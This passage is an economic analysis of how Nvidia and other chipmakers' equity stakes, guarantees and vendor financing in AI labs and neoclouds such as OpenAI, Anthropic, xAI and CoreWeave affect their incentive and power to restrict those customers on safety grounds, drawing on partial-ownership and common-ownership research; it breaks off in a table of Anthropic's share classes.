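# Chipmakers as part-owners and financiers of AI labs: effects on their willingness and power to restrict customers

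## How chipmakers came to own and finance their customers

Companies that make AI chips have become part-owners of many of their customers. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, has gone furthest. It owns shares in other businesses worth roughly $100 billion, and it has also promised to cover some customers' rents and to pay for computing capacity that others cannot sell. Its competitors AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon have made their own deals with the same small group of AI developers.

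Financial commentators mostly worry about what these ties would do in a downturn, but the ties also matter for AI safety. An advanced AI system takes an enormous number of chips to build and run, so a supplier that refused to sell could slow or stop a developer whose conduct looked dangerous. It is much less clear whether a supplier would do that to a company it partly owns.

### Labs, neoclouds and vendor financing

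A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most relevant here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). Their models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. Labs rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies. The biggest of these, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are often called hyperscalers and have long paid for chips largely out of their own profits. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, are newer cloud companies that specialize in buying AI chips and renting out their use. They have no established, profitable business to fund these purchases, so they depend on investors and lenders.

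An equity stake is a holding of shares in a company. It always carries a financial interest, meaning a portion of the company's gains and losses, and may also carry control rights, such as votes, vetoes or a board seat. A supplier-investor is a company that sells chips or computing capacity to a customer and also owns part of that customer.

Vendor financing is money, credit or guarantees that a seller gives a customer and that help the customer buy the seller's products, such as a carmaker's loan to a car buyer. Nvidia's simplest form of vendor financing is extra time to pay. Customers normally have to pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its report for the quarter to 26 July that it gives some financially strong customers between 90 days and a year. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in six months, partly because sales were growing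 and partly because of those longer terms.

In circular financing, a supplier provides money or credit that returns to it as purchases. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* describes this as "you buy from me, I invest in you", an arrangement that goes well until a problem on one side becomes a problem for both.

### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia pays a lab one dollar for newly issued shares, so the money goes to the lab and not to an existing shareholder. The lab spends the dollar on computing from a server manufacturer or cloud company, which buys GPUs from Nvidia. If the whole dollar comes back this way, Nvidia records a dollar of revenue. Its gross margin in the quarter to July 2026 was 75 percent, so those products cost about 25 cents to make. Nvidia then holds a dollar's worth of shares at a net cost of about 25 cents, before research,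 salaries and tax.

In practice, only part of each dollar Nvidia invests in a lab returns to Nvidia, because the lab also pays for staff, electricity and other companies' chips, and the firms between the lab and Nvidia keep a margin. The investment also produces no extra sale if the lab would have bought the same chips with another investor's money, or if Nvidia could have sold them to someone else. In that case, Nvidia has bought a dollar of shares for a dollar, like any other investor.

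Nvidia's money takes a longer route back when it goes through a neocloud, and each dollar invested can lead to more than a dollar of sales. Nvidia first buys shares in the neocloud. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so lenders treat Nvidia's investment as protection against losses and lend the neocloud more money, secured by its chips and rental contracts. The neocloud spends both the invested and the borrowed money on Nvidia systems. It then rents the machines to a lab, which may pay with money that Nvidia invested in the lab.

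Under what it calls AI cloud agreements, Nvidia also commits to rent capacity on the products it sells to cloud companies. The cloud company can withdraw that capacity whenever another customer offers a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. If the business meets certain criteria, Nvidia receives a share of what those other customers pay. The commitments came to $36 billion in July 2026. *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (박, 2026) reports that they had fallen to $32 billion by late October, and that they bind Nvidia only once the neocloud has raised the money for its equipment and has the data centre running. Nvidia can thus supply a neocloud, own shares in it, rent the capacity other customers don't take and share in its revenue.

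Providing credit can also lead to ownership. Nvidia reported in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April that it had guaranteed partners' building leases in exchange for warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price.

### How much Nvidia owns

Nvidia's equity holdings grew from $2.2 billion in July 2024 to about $7 billion in July 2025 and $99 billion on 26 July 2026, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia's quarterly report supports the last figure, listing $47.7 billion in public companies, $47.9 billion in private ones and $3.3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure, for a total of $98.9 billion. It also lists $3.8 billion in private holdings for July 2025, which is consistent with a total of about $7 billion.

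A good part of this is rising prices. Nvidia began the six months to July 2026 with holdings of $40.0 billion. It then bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded $23.7 billion of gains. In billions of dollars:

40.0 + 42.4 − 7.2 + 23.7 = 98.9

Gains account for about two fifths of the half-year's increase, and net purchases for the rest. Two thirds of the gains came in the first three months.

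Not all of these companies are customers, although the headline on Dina's article describes the whole $99 billion as shares in companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's largest public holding on 30 June was its stake in Intel, which cost $5 billion and was worth $30 billion. Intel is itself a chipmaker, and the two companies agreed in 2025 to develop processors together. Other holdings of between $2 billion and $5 billion each include Coherent, which makes optical components, Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, and the telecoms manufacturer Nokia. Customers make up a larger share of Nvidia's investments when these are measured by what Nvidia paid. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told analysts that nearly $50 billion had gone into frontier labs, about ten times the cost of the Intel stake.

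Nvidia kept buying shares in AI companies through the autumn. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, took the $58.1 billion from Nvidia's results for the nine months to 25 October, compared with $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025. Nvidia had reported $42.4 billion by July, which implies purchases of $15.7 billion in the last three months. *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (webindia123, 2026) gets its total for Nvidia's holdings by adding two lines of the October balance sheet, so it omits public shares that Nvidia has agreed to keep for longer. The same two lines came to $93.9 billion in July, about $16 billion less. Nearly all of the increase was new buying, since net gains in the quarter were only $1.8 billion.

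Nvidia could not quickly sell about 85 percent of its holdings in other companies. In July, $36.9 billion of the public shares it held were under lock-up, an agreement not to sell them for a time, and the private shares have no ready market. Nvidia had also promised to invest another $25 billion, including $18 billion by January 2027.

The table lists the stakes in customers that matter most for the questions of safety and supply.

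| Company | Nvidia's investment | What the company buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (lab) | September 2025: letter of intent for up to $100 billion. February 2026: $30 billion | Use of Nvidia systems, mostly through cloud and data-centre companies |
| Anthropic (lab) | November 2025: up to $10 billion | Use of Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud, within a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft |
| xAI (lab), part of SpaceX since February 2026 | October 2025: up to $2 billion, by press reports. SpaceX shares worth $21 billion on 30 June 2026 | Nvidia GPUs for its own data centres |
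| CoreWeave (neocloud) | January 2026: $2 billion, on top of an older stake | Nvidia GPUs to rent out |
| Nebius (neocloud) | March 2026: $2 billion | Nvidia GPUs to rent out |
| Nscale (neocloud) | September 2025: £500 million | Nvidia GPUs to rent out |

In a non-binding letter of intent in September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). In February 2026, Nvidia instead committed $30 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round. The $30 billion is still Nvidia's largest single commitment to any company.

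The xAI entry is the least certain. Early reports put Nvidia's investment at up to $2 billion. In the quarter to July, however, Nvidia reclassified $12.3 billion of its holdings from private to public, mainly because the companies had begun trading on an exchange. SpaceX probably accounted for most of that amount, so Nvidia had probably invested much more than the early reports suggested.

The other chip suppliers have made different arrangements. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy AMD shares, which would make the customer a part-owner of the supplier. Broadcom agreed the same month to build custom chips with OpenAI, without any exchange of shares. Google rents its own chips to Anthropic and held about 14 percent of the company in early 2025, in non-voting shares. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and supplies it with Trainium chips. It also committed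 up to $50 billion to OpenAI in the February 2026 funding round.

### The flywheel and its critics

Nvidia says its customers have more demand than credit. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* described cloud firms and model makers as "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". A young company with a full order book may still fail to get a twenty-year lease, because the landlord doubts that it will last twenty years. Nvidia provides money or a guarantee, most conspicuously its guarantee of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Dina reported that Kress calls the arrangement a flywheel, a business term for a loop in which each turn makes the next one easier. Investment gets the customer its data centre, the data centre brings in paying users, and their payments buy more chips.

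Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, calls it overreaching. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because if spending on AI falters, it sells fewer chips and its stakes in the buyers lose value at the same time. He added that a cynic could conclude that Nvidia was generating its own demand. Kisner thinks Nvidia can afford the purchases, and he believes that stock markets have rewarded the company for them. But Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 percent on the day in the summer of 2026 when news spread that it might guarantee $250 billion for the Ohio project, and the price of insurance against default on its bonds jumped, Axios reported. Nvidia later signed a guarantee for less than half that amount.

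The flywheel and the circle are the same loop, and the disagreement is over whether enough money enters it from people and businesses that pay to use AI. Nvidia's sales were $177.8 billion in the first half of the fiscal year and, as it announced in November, $115.8 billion in the third quarter. The $58.1 billion it spent on shares is about a fifth of that total, so at most about a fifth of its sales could have been its own money returning. But this rough calculation leaves out what neoclouds can borrow because Nvidia has invested in them and what customers can finance because of its guarantees, so Nvidia's support could have helped fund more than a fifth of its sales.

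The Federal Reserve described how chipmakers finance their customers in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, summarised in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips that secure a loan: if the borrower fails and the chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed minimum, the maker pays the shortfall. Chip designers and hyperscalers usually buy shares in the same borrowers, and the Fed called the combination circular financing. It warned that these companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that big technology companies have made $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt, and that at seven companies leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than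 debt. On a smaller scale, Nvidia could owe up to $3.5 billion on its lease guarantees for cloud firms, yet it judged their fair value "not significant" because accountants value a guarantee by what it will probably cost.

The Fed is concerned with how losses spread, which would worry it even if AI posed no dangers. But its description shows that suppliers that own shares in a customer tend to extend it credit too, so a supplier considering cutting off a customer has to take both into account.

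Jensen Huang, who built this strategy and had led Nvidia for 33 years, resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November 2026. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement and made Kress interim chief executive while it looks for a successor. Kress, who remains finance chief, has been the flywheel's main public defender and now has the final say on it, at least for a time. On her first earnings call in charge, five days later, she promised that Nvidia would look closely at each customer's strength and plans before helping to finance a data centre. Kisner expects her to continue Huang's approach with "a little more conservatism". The latest figures can't confirm this because they date from October, before she took over. Over that quarter, commitments to neoclouds fell, while the most that Nvidia could owe on its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion.

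### The supplier as enforcer of safety

The idea that chip and cloud companies could help keep AI safe predates most of these investments. In February 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments would find chips easier to control than software or training data. Chips are physical goods that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. A government could therefore see who is building large systems, steer computing power towards uses it favours, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them.

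A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and different co-authors, applied the idea to cloud companies. A cloud provider already knows who its customers are and roughly how much computing they use. The paper proposed that providers act as intermediaries between the state and AI developers by keeping their own systems secure, keeping records, checking what customers were doing, and acting against those who broke the rules.

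In both proposals, the state makes the rules and the supplier helps carry them out. A supplier might also decide on its own to refuse, delay or attach conditions to sales because of how a customer handles safety. Doing so costs the supplier money, so it needs its own reason to do it when no law requires it. Owning part of a customer changes the supplier's reasons for restricting it. Nvidia's ownership stakes were minor when the two papers came out, since its entire equity portfolio was worth $2.2 billion that July. Cloud companies already had large stakes, with Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

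Does owning part of a customer make a supplier less willing to restrict that customer on safety grounds, or does it give the supplier a way to push for safer conduct?

Ownership may make a chipmaker more lenient. A chipmaker that only sells to a customer loses the sale if it turns that customer away, but when chips are scarce it may soon find another buyer. A chipmaker that has also invested in the customer reduces the value of its stake and may have to pay out on its guarantees, so it has a strong reason to judge the customer's conduct leniently.

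The opposing view is that ownership gives a chipmaker influence over its customers. An investor can get information, access to executives and sometimes contractual powers that a seller lacks, and it can use them without stopping deliveries. When Nvidia announced its investment in Safe Superintelligence, a secretive lab led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, it said it had obtained "rare access" to the lab's research. An owner also bears part of the loss if a careless customer causes a disaster, so it has a reason for caution that a seller who has already been paid does not.

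## What a supplier gains and loses by restricting a customer it partly owns

A supplier that restricts a customer gives up income now and may lower the chance of an expensive accident later. Both effects are financial, so one calculation can compare them. If the supplier cares only about its own finances, it will restrict the customer when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Executives may also act from conscience, and the calculation shows how much money they would have to be willing to give up.

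### The cost of withholding chips

The cost to the supplier has three parts:

cost = (1 − r) × M + s × F + E

- M is the gross profit on the chips that the supplier withholds, and r is the fraction of that profit it recovers by selling the chips to someone else.
- s is the supplier's ownership share, and F is the amount by which the customer's value falls because it has fewer chips.
- E is the rise in the payments the supplier can expect to make on its guarantees. It equals the guaranteed amount, times the rise in the probability of default, times the fraction of the guaranteed amount that the supplier would lose in a default.

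A supplier that sells to the customer but has no financial ties to it faces only the first part.

In an illustrative case, a supplier owns 4 percent of a lab worth $750 billion and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments on the lab's data centre. It withholds $10 billion of chips, on which it would have earned a 75 percent gross margin. As a result, the lab's value falls by 10 percent and its probability of default rises by one percentage point. If the lab defaulted, the supplier would lose 40 percent of what it guaranteed, because another tenant would cover the rest.

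Some of these figures resemble Nvidia's. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October, its guarantee in Ohio is capped at $105 billion, and its commitment to OpenAI is $30 billion, or 4 percent of $750 billion. The fall in the lab's value, the rise in default risk and the 40 percent loss are guesses. The $10 billion of chips is small for Nvidia, which sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in that quarter, or $10 billion every eight or nine days.

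The costs, in billions of dollars, depend on whether the supplier can find another buyer:

| | No one else buys the chips | Another customer buys them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross profit lost on the chips | 7.50 | 0 |
| Fall in the value of the stake (4% × 75) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Rise in expected guarantee payments (105 × 1% × 40%) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **Cost without the financial ties** | **7.50** | **0** |
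| **Cost with the financial ties** | **10.92** | **3.42** |

The supplier would lose $7.5 billion if it hadn't yet paid to make the chips. If it had already made them and nobody else wanted them, it would lose the full $10 billion.

The ties add $3.4 billion to the cost of turning the customer away in both columns. When no one else wants the chips, the ties raise that cost from $7.5 billion to $10.9 billion, so they change the decision only if the safety benefit lies between those two figures. When chips are scarce and another buyer is waiting, the $3.4 billion is the whole cost. A supplier without ties would then turn the customer away for any safety benefit at all, but a part-owner would need a benefit of more than $3.4 billion. The two ranges are equally wide, but ties matter most when chips are scarce because a supplier will probably have many small worries about its customers and few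 enormous ones, so more of its decisions will fall in the lower range.

A supplier also stands to lose more on its stake if it restricts a lab during a chip shortage, because a lab that can't replace the missing chips through another chipmaker or a cloud company loses more of its value than one that can.

In late 2026, Nvidia could presumably have found other buyers for most of the chips it withheld from a customer, because chips were probably scarce. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's own suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital from Nvidia to do it, Osmonbekov reported. Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the following quarter and growth of about 75 percent for the next fiscal year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026).

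Nvidia may not be able to resell everything it withholds on the same terms, though. It says that many of its customers need more financing than their credit can support, so the next buyer may also need an investment or a guarantee. In that case, Nvidia would recover the lost profit but take on a new risk.

### The value of preventing an accident

On the other side of the calculation is the loss that the supplier avoids:

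benefit = p × (s × A + B)

Here p is the fall in the probability of a serious accident, A is the fall in the lab's value if one happened, and B is the damage to the supplier's own business. In such an accident, a model could escape its developer's control or help someone carry out a devastating attack.

Suppose the restriction cuts the probability of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent. If an accident would halve the lab's value, the supplier's stake would lose $15 billion, so the lower risk is worth $0.15 billion. The supplier's own business is also exposed. Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on 18 November 2026, and if an accident would wipe out 30 percent of it, or $1.11 trillion, the lower risk is worth $11.1 billion.

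Restricting the lab brings a total benefit of about $11.3 billion. It costs the supplier $10.9 billion in the worst case and $3.4 billion if another buyer takes the chips. On these assumptions, even a supplier with large financial ties to the lab should restrict it. But almost all of the benefit comes from protecting the supplier's own business, and a supplier with no stake in the lab would have the same reason to act.

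The stake by itself works strongly in the other direction. It adds $3 billion to the cost and $0.15 billion to the benefit. For it to make the supplier more willing to withhold chips, p × s × A would have to be larger than s × F. The ownership share appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

p > F ÷ A = 75 ÷ 375 = 20 percentage points

Owning part of the lab would give the supplier a reason to impose the restriction only if the restriction cut the probability of an accident by more than 20 percentage points. This threshold is the same whether the supplier owns 1 percent or 40 percent. An owner shares in the loss from an accident, as the optimistic view of ownership holds, but it also shares in the loss from a chip shortage, which is certain if the supplier cuts the lab off.

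The same condition is much easier to meet for precautions that cost the lab little. Suppose the supplier asks for tighter security or more testing before a release, and this lowers the lab's value by 0.1 percent, or $0.75 billion. The expected value of the supplier's stake still rises if the request reduces the risk of an accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. Ownership therefore gives a supplier a reason to ask for cheap precautions, but also a reason not to stop deliveries.

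Guarantees can also give a supplier reasons both for and against restricting a lab. A lab ruined by an accident might default, and the supplier would then owe up to $42 billion in the example. Cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth $0.42 billion, the same amount the guarantee added to the cost of restricting the lab. Whether a guarantee favours leniency depends on whether a chip shortage or the lab's own recklessness is more likely to bankrupt it.

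The next table changes one assumption at a time. It shows the results for a supplier with financial ties, in billions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Cost, no other buyer | Cost, another buyer | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10.9 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| The lab's value falls by 30 percent, not 10 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Default risk rises by 10 points, not 1 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
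| The supplier owns 14 percent of the lab, not 4 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| An accident costs the supplier 10 percent of its value, not 30 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| The restriction cuts accident risk by 0.1 points, not 1 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Any one of these changes is enough to make the restriction a net loss if the supplier has no other buyer, but only the last is enough if it has one. In that case, a supplier without ties to the customer would face no cost and would restrict it for a benefit of $1.1 billion, while the part-owner would keep selling.

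The result depends mostly on p and B, which nobody has measured. Accounting figures such as the profit margin, the ownership share and the size of the guarantee are unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of about two, but an estimate of how much a restriction reduces the risk of a disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An executive who wants to keep selling can therefore find a defensible estimate that supports doing so, and financial ties give executives more reason to look for one.

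B depends on whether an accident would damage the whole industry or a single lab. If governments responded by halting the training of large models everywhere, 30 percent might be too low. If users moved to a more careful competitor, which then bought the chips, the supplier's own business might lose almost nothing. The benefit of restricting the lab would then be only the $0.15 billion that comes through the stake, far less than the cost in either column.

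As for p, a restriction might not make anyone safer. In a shortage, the supplier can sell the withheld chips to someone else and lose little money, but the new buyer could be just as careless as the lab that lost them. A lab with too few chips might also raise the risk by cutting its safety research first to protect its products. Refusing chips only until the lab fixes a particular problem avoids some of this, and it lowers the lab's value less than a permanent refusal would.

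The calculation covers only the supplier's own losses. If an accident cost the rest of the world $20 trillion, the calculation would include only the $1.1 trillion fall in the supplier's value. So even a supplier that estimated every term correctly would restrict its customers less often than the public would want, whether or not it had financial ties to them.

### Financial interest without control

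The calculation does not include voting rights. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) gives economists' standard reason for treating financial interest and control separately. A financial interest changes how the owner behaves, because the owner gains when the other company does well, while control changes how the other company behaves.

Salop and O'Brien's framework extends the usual analysis of mergers between competitors, so it doesn't directly cover a supplier and its customer. In their framework, an airline that owns 20 percent of a rival's profits but has no say in its decisions has less reason to undercut the rival's fares, because it bears a fifth of any profit the rival loses. The rival sets its fares as before. This reasoning extends easily to a supplier with a non-voting stake in its customer, such as the one Google held in Anthropic. The supplier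 already decides whom to supply, and it doesn't need votes to take the value of its shares into account.

Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, modelled suppliers and customers directly. In their model, two firms compete with each other and buy from the same suppliers, and one supplier owns part of one of the firms. The question is when that supplier will refuse to sell to the other firm, which economists call foreclosure. By refusing, the supplier loses its profit on those sales. The firm it partly owns gains because its competitor is now weaker, but the supplier receives only its share of that gain. It therefore refuses only if

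s × (gain of the partly owned firm) ≥ supplier's own lost profit

If the supplier owns 4 percent of the lab and loses $7.5 billion of profit by refusing a sale, the lab's value would have to rise by $187.5 billion, a quarter of its value in the example, for the supplier to break even. Few refusals would raise it that much. If another buyer takes the chips, however, the supplier loses almost no profit, and a small rise in the lab's value is enough to cover the loss.

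When a supplier restricts a lab it partly owns on safety grounds, it shares in the lab's loss as well as bearing its own. The stake therefore makes the supplier slower to restrict its own lab and quicker to restrict that lab's competitors, especially when chips are scarce. If the supplier cited safety when it cut off a lab in which it held no shares, outsiders would have reason to ask whether it was protecting its investment, and antitrust authorities might ask too.

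Levy and colleagues state that a supplier needs no control over its customer for any of this, so the model suits a non-voting stake. A supplier that did control its customer could overcharge it, because the supplier would keep all of the extra money and bear only its share of the customer's loss. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* shows that the scope for taking profits out of a company in this way affects the incentive to cut off rivals. Depending on how well the law protects minority shareholders, that incentive can be stronger than, weaker than or the same as it would be after a full merger.

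Other assumptions fit the chip market less well. In the model, a supplier can serve both firms at the same cost per firm, so it never runs short. Levy and colleagues also assume that a refusal is public and irreversible. Otherwise the refusal would collapse, because the supplier could profit by quietly offering to sell to the excluded firm. A refusal on safety grounds is usually meant to be reversible, so that the lab has a reason to improve. The supplier may then be tempted to resume sales before the lab improves, and a lab that knows this may wait instead of improving.

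The model's explanation of why a supplier buys a stake is the part that fits Nvidia's investments least well. In the model, the supplier buys shares from existing owners. If those owners are many and small, they hold out for a price that includes whatever they would gain from the rival's exclusion, so the supplier can't profit from buying a stake to exclude the rival. A bargain is possible only with a controlling shareholder who owns enough of the firm. Nvidia mostly buys new shares directly from companies that need money for computing, and it profits from the chips they then buy.

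AMD's warrant lets OpenAI buy shares in AMD but gives AMD no share in OpenAI's losses, so AMD would lose only sales if it withheld chips. OpenAI would have a reason to want its competitors cut off, but Levy and colleagues find that a customer must first control the supplier. They consider a customer's stake in a supplier more dangerous for competition than a supplier's stake in a customer, because a customer that gains control with a small stake leaves the supplier's other shareholders to bear most of the lost sales. Control may not require a large stake. British regulators concluded that the broadcaster BSkyB could materially influence its rival ITV with 17.9 percent of the shares.

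Evidence from other industries mostly suggests that companies treat their affiliates better. Levy and colleagues cite five studies of cable television in which operators favoured affiliated networks and tended to exclude others. As a counterexample, they cite the Chicago and North Western railroad, whose shares rose on news that made Union Pacific more likely to gain effective control with a partial stake. This suggests that investors did not expect Union Pacific to turn away other railroads' traffic at the smaller company's expense.

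Freeman found in 2019 that suppliers and customers stay together longer when the same investors own shares in both (cited in Azar and Vives, 2025, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*). This is what one would expect if ownership makes a supplier reluctant to drop a customer. But longer relationships could also reflect better cooperation, and the owners Freeman studied were outside investors, not the suppliers themselves.

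### Owning several rival labs

Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent, which compete for the same users, so the others gain some of what one lab loses. A supplier with stakes in all the main labs therefore has less reason to protect any one of them. In the example, the restricted lab lost $75 billion of value. If $50 billion of that moved to a rival in which the supplier also held 4 percent, the supplier would get $2 billion back. If the rival also bought the withheld chips, the restriction would cost the supplier $1.4 billion in total, compared with $3.4 billion if it owned only part of the first lab.

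A supplier that owns part of every lab also bears some of the harm that each lab does to the others. A disaster at one lab could bring strict regulation or a loss of public trust for all of them, which would reduce the value of each of the supplier's stakes. A lab that rushes out a model before testing it properly also puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. The head start may appeal to someone who owns shares only in that lab, but the supplier gets little from it because the leader's gain is mostly the other labs' loss.

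But a supplier also profits when labs race each other to buy chips. Suppose two labs each spend another $10 billion on chips to keep up with one another, and neither gets ahead. A supplier that owns 4 percent of both bears $0.8 billion of their combined $20 billion loss, but earns $15 billion of gross profit on the chips, a margin of 75 percent. It would prefer that both labs hold back only if it owned more than 75 percent of them. This can change in a shortage, because the supplier could have sold the same chips to someone else. It then still bears the $0.8 billion loss, and gains only if the labs' bidding drives up the price of chips.

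Whether shared owners soften competition is disputed, and most of the dispute has been about American airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) uses data from 2001 to 2014 to examine whether fares on a route rose when the airlines flying it came to have more owners in common. The airlines' largest shareholders were often the same few investment companies. Airlines make a good test because each route is a separate market with public data on fares and passengers.

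The measure of common ownership on a route multiplies the market shares of each pair of airlines by the weight that one should give the other's profits if its managers serve shareholders who own both. It counts each pair twice, once in each direction, and adds up the results. If two airlines split a route equally and each gives the other's profits 40 percent of the weight it gives its own, the measure is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the airlines have separate owners, it is zero.

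*Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, in its 2017 working-paper version, estimated that airline fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Passenger numbers tended to fall where common ownership rose, which counts against the explanation that investors had bought into routes with growing demand. A second estimate used the investment company BlackRock's 2009 purchase of its competitor Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of the two portfolios, so expected changes in fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. By this estimate, common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent, and the purchase itself raised them by about half a percent.

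Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that ownership explained little of the link between measured common ownership and fares. The measure combines ownership with market shares, which can move together with fares for many reasons besides common ownership. The link remained large when they replaced only the ownership data with placebo data, but disappeared when they replaced only the market shares.

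Dennis and colleagues also questioned how much power the shareholders had. At least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied, but the original analysis treated its shareholders as though they still had full control and a full claim on profits. When Dennis and colleagues assumed that these shareholders lost either control or their claim on profits, the link weakened considerably. It was also no longer statistically significant when they assumed that shareholders exert influence by threatening to sell rather than by voting.

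*A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022) replied that the placebo test by Dennis and colleagues contained an error. If two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the test set the departed airline's share to zero but kept the other's at 50 percent, so the supposedly fixed market shares no longer added up to 100 percent. The test's measure therefore changed whenever an airline entered or left a route, even if ownership stayed the same. When Azar and colleagues used only changes in ownership among airlines that were present in consecutive quarters, the link between common ownership and fares returned, and was stronger than in the original study.

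The reply is convincing on the placebo test, the critique's main point. The separate objections about bankruptcy and control leave the size of the effect uncertain. They also touch on a gap in the theory. O'Brien (2019) pointed out in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control, and he considered the empirical work poorly connected to the theory.

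This uncertainty matters more for whether Nvidia's stakes make AI labs race less than for whether they affect which labs get chips. The stakes would make labs race less only if the labs' managers took Nvidia's other holdings into account, just as airline managers would have to consider their shareholders' other airlines. A small shareholder may not have that effect. But Nvidia's managers can consider its whole portfolio when they allocate chips, without anyone else's cooperation.

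Azar and Vives revisited the airlines and separated common ownership within the industry from ownership that links airlines to companies in other industries, a distinction that applies well to a chipmaker. Common ownership within the industry was associated with higher fares, and ownership across industries with lower ones. They argue that businesses in other industries benefit when airlines expand, so an investor who also owns those businesses wants more flights and cheaper tickets. In their model, an equal increase in both kinds of ownership narrows the gap between prices and costs if the firms in an industry are alike.

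Nvidia's shares in competing labs give it a reason to want less rivalry between them, but its chip business gives it a much stronger reason to want them to expand, and faster expansion of AI is not necessarily good for safety.

Owners with broad portfolios sometimes restrain one company to benefit the others they own. Azar and Vives cite research by Condon on large investors who successfully pressed oil companies to adopt targets for cutting carbon emissions. Unlike those investors, Nvidia sells to the companies it would be pressing, so a similar campaign would mean asking its own customers to buy less, unless it requested only precautions that left their chip orders unchanged.

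## Votes, board seats and what a minority shareholder can demand

Owning part of a lab gives a supplier a reason to ask for precautions that put little burden on the lab, but the lab doesn't have to agree. A shareholder's power to insist depends on the rights attached to its shares and on who holds the other votes.

### Powers that come with shares

A shareholder's strongest power is electing directors. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the company's largest decisions, so shareholders who elect most of the board control the company. Electing one director out of seven gives a shareholder much less power, because that director can see the board's papers and argue but needs three others to agree to win a vote. Directors also owe their legal duties to the company they serve, so a chipmaker's nominee on a lab's board can't simply follow the chipmaker's orders.

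A veto lets an investor block certain decisions, such as a merger or the creation of a new class of shares, but it doesn't let the investor initiate them. Investors in private companies often negotiate vetoes to protect the value of their shares. A veto over the release of a new model would be a powerful safety tool, but no chip supplier has announced that it holds one.

Board observers attend meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft had the right to send one to OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024. Information rights are weaker still. They usually entitle an investor to see accounts and budgets, which contain little about how a model behaved in a safety test.

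An investor needs no special rights to raise concerns privately with a company's managers, which is called engagement. It can also refuse to put money into the next funding round, which hurts the company more if the investor was expected to provide a large share of the money. Nvidia's $30 billion was 27 percent of what OpenAI raised in February 2026, and OpenAI would have struggled to replace it quickly. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Nvidia provided about 8 percent of the money.

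Selling its shares is usually a minority shareholder's weakest option. The buyer takes the seller's place, the company loses no money, and its managers have less reason to listen to the former shareholder.

### Nvidia's position at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC. These buyers paid the same $83 a share as the public but received Class N shares, one of five classes that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.

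| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
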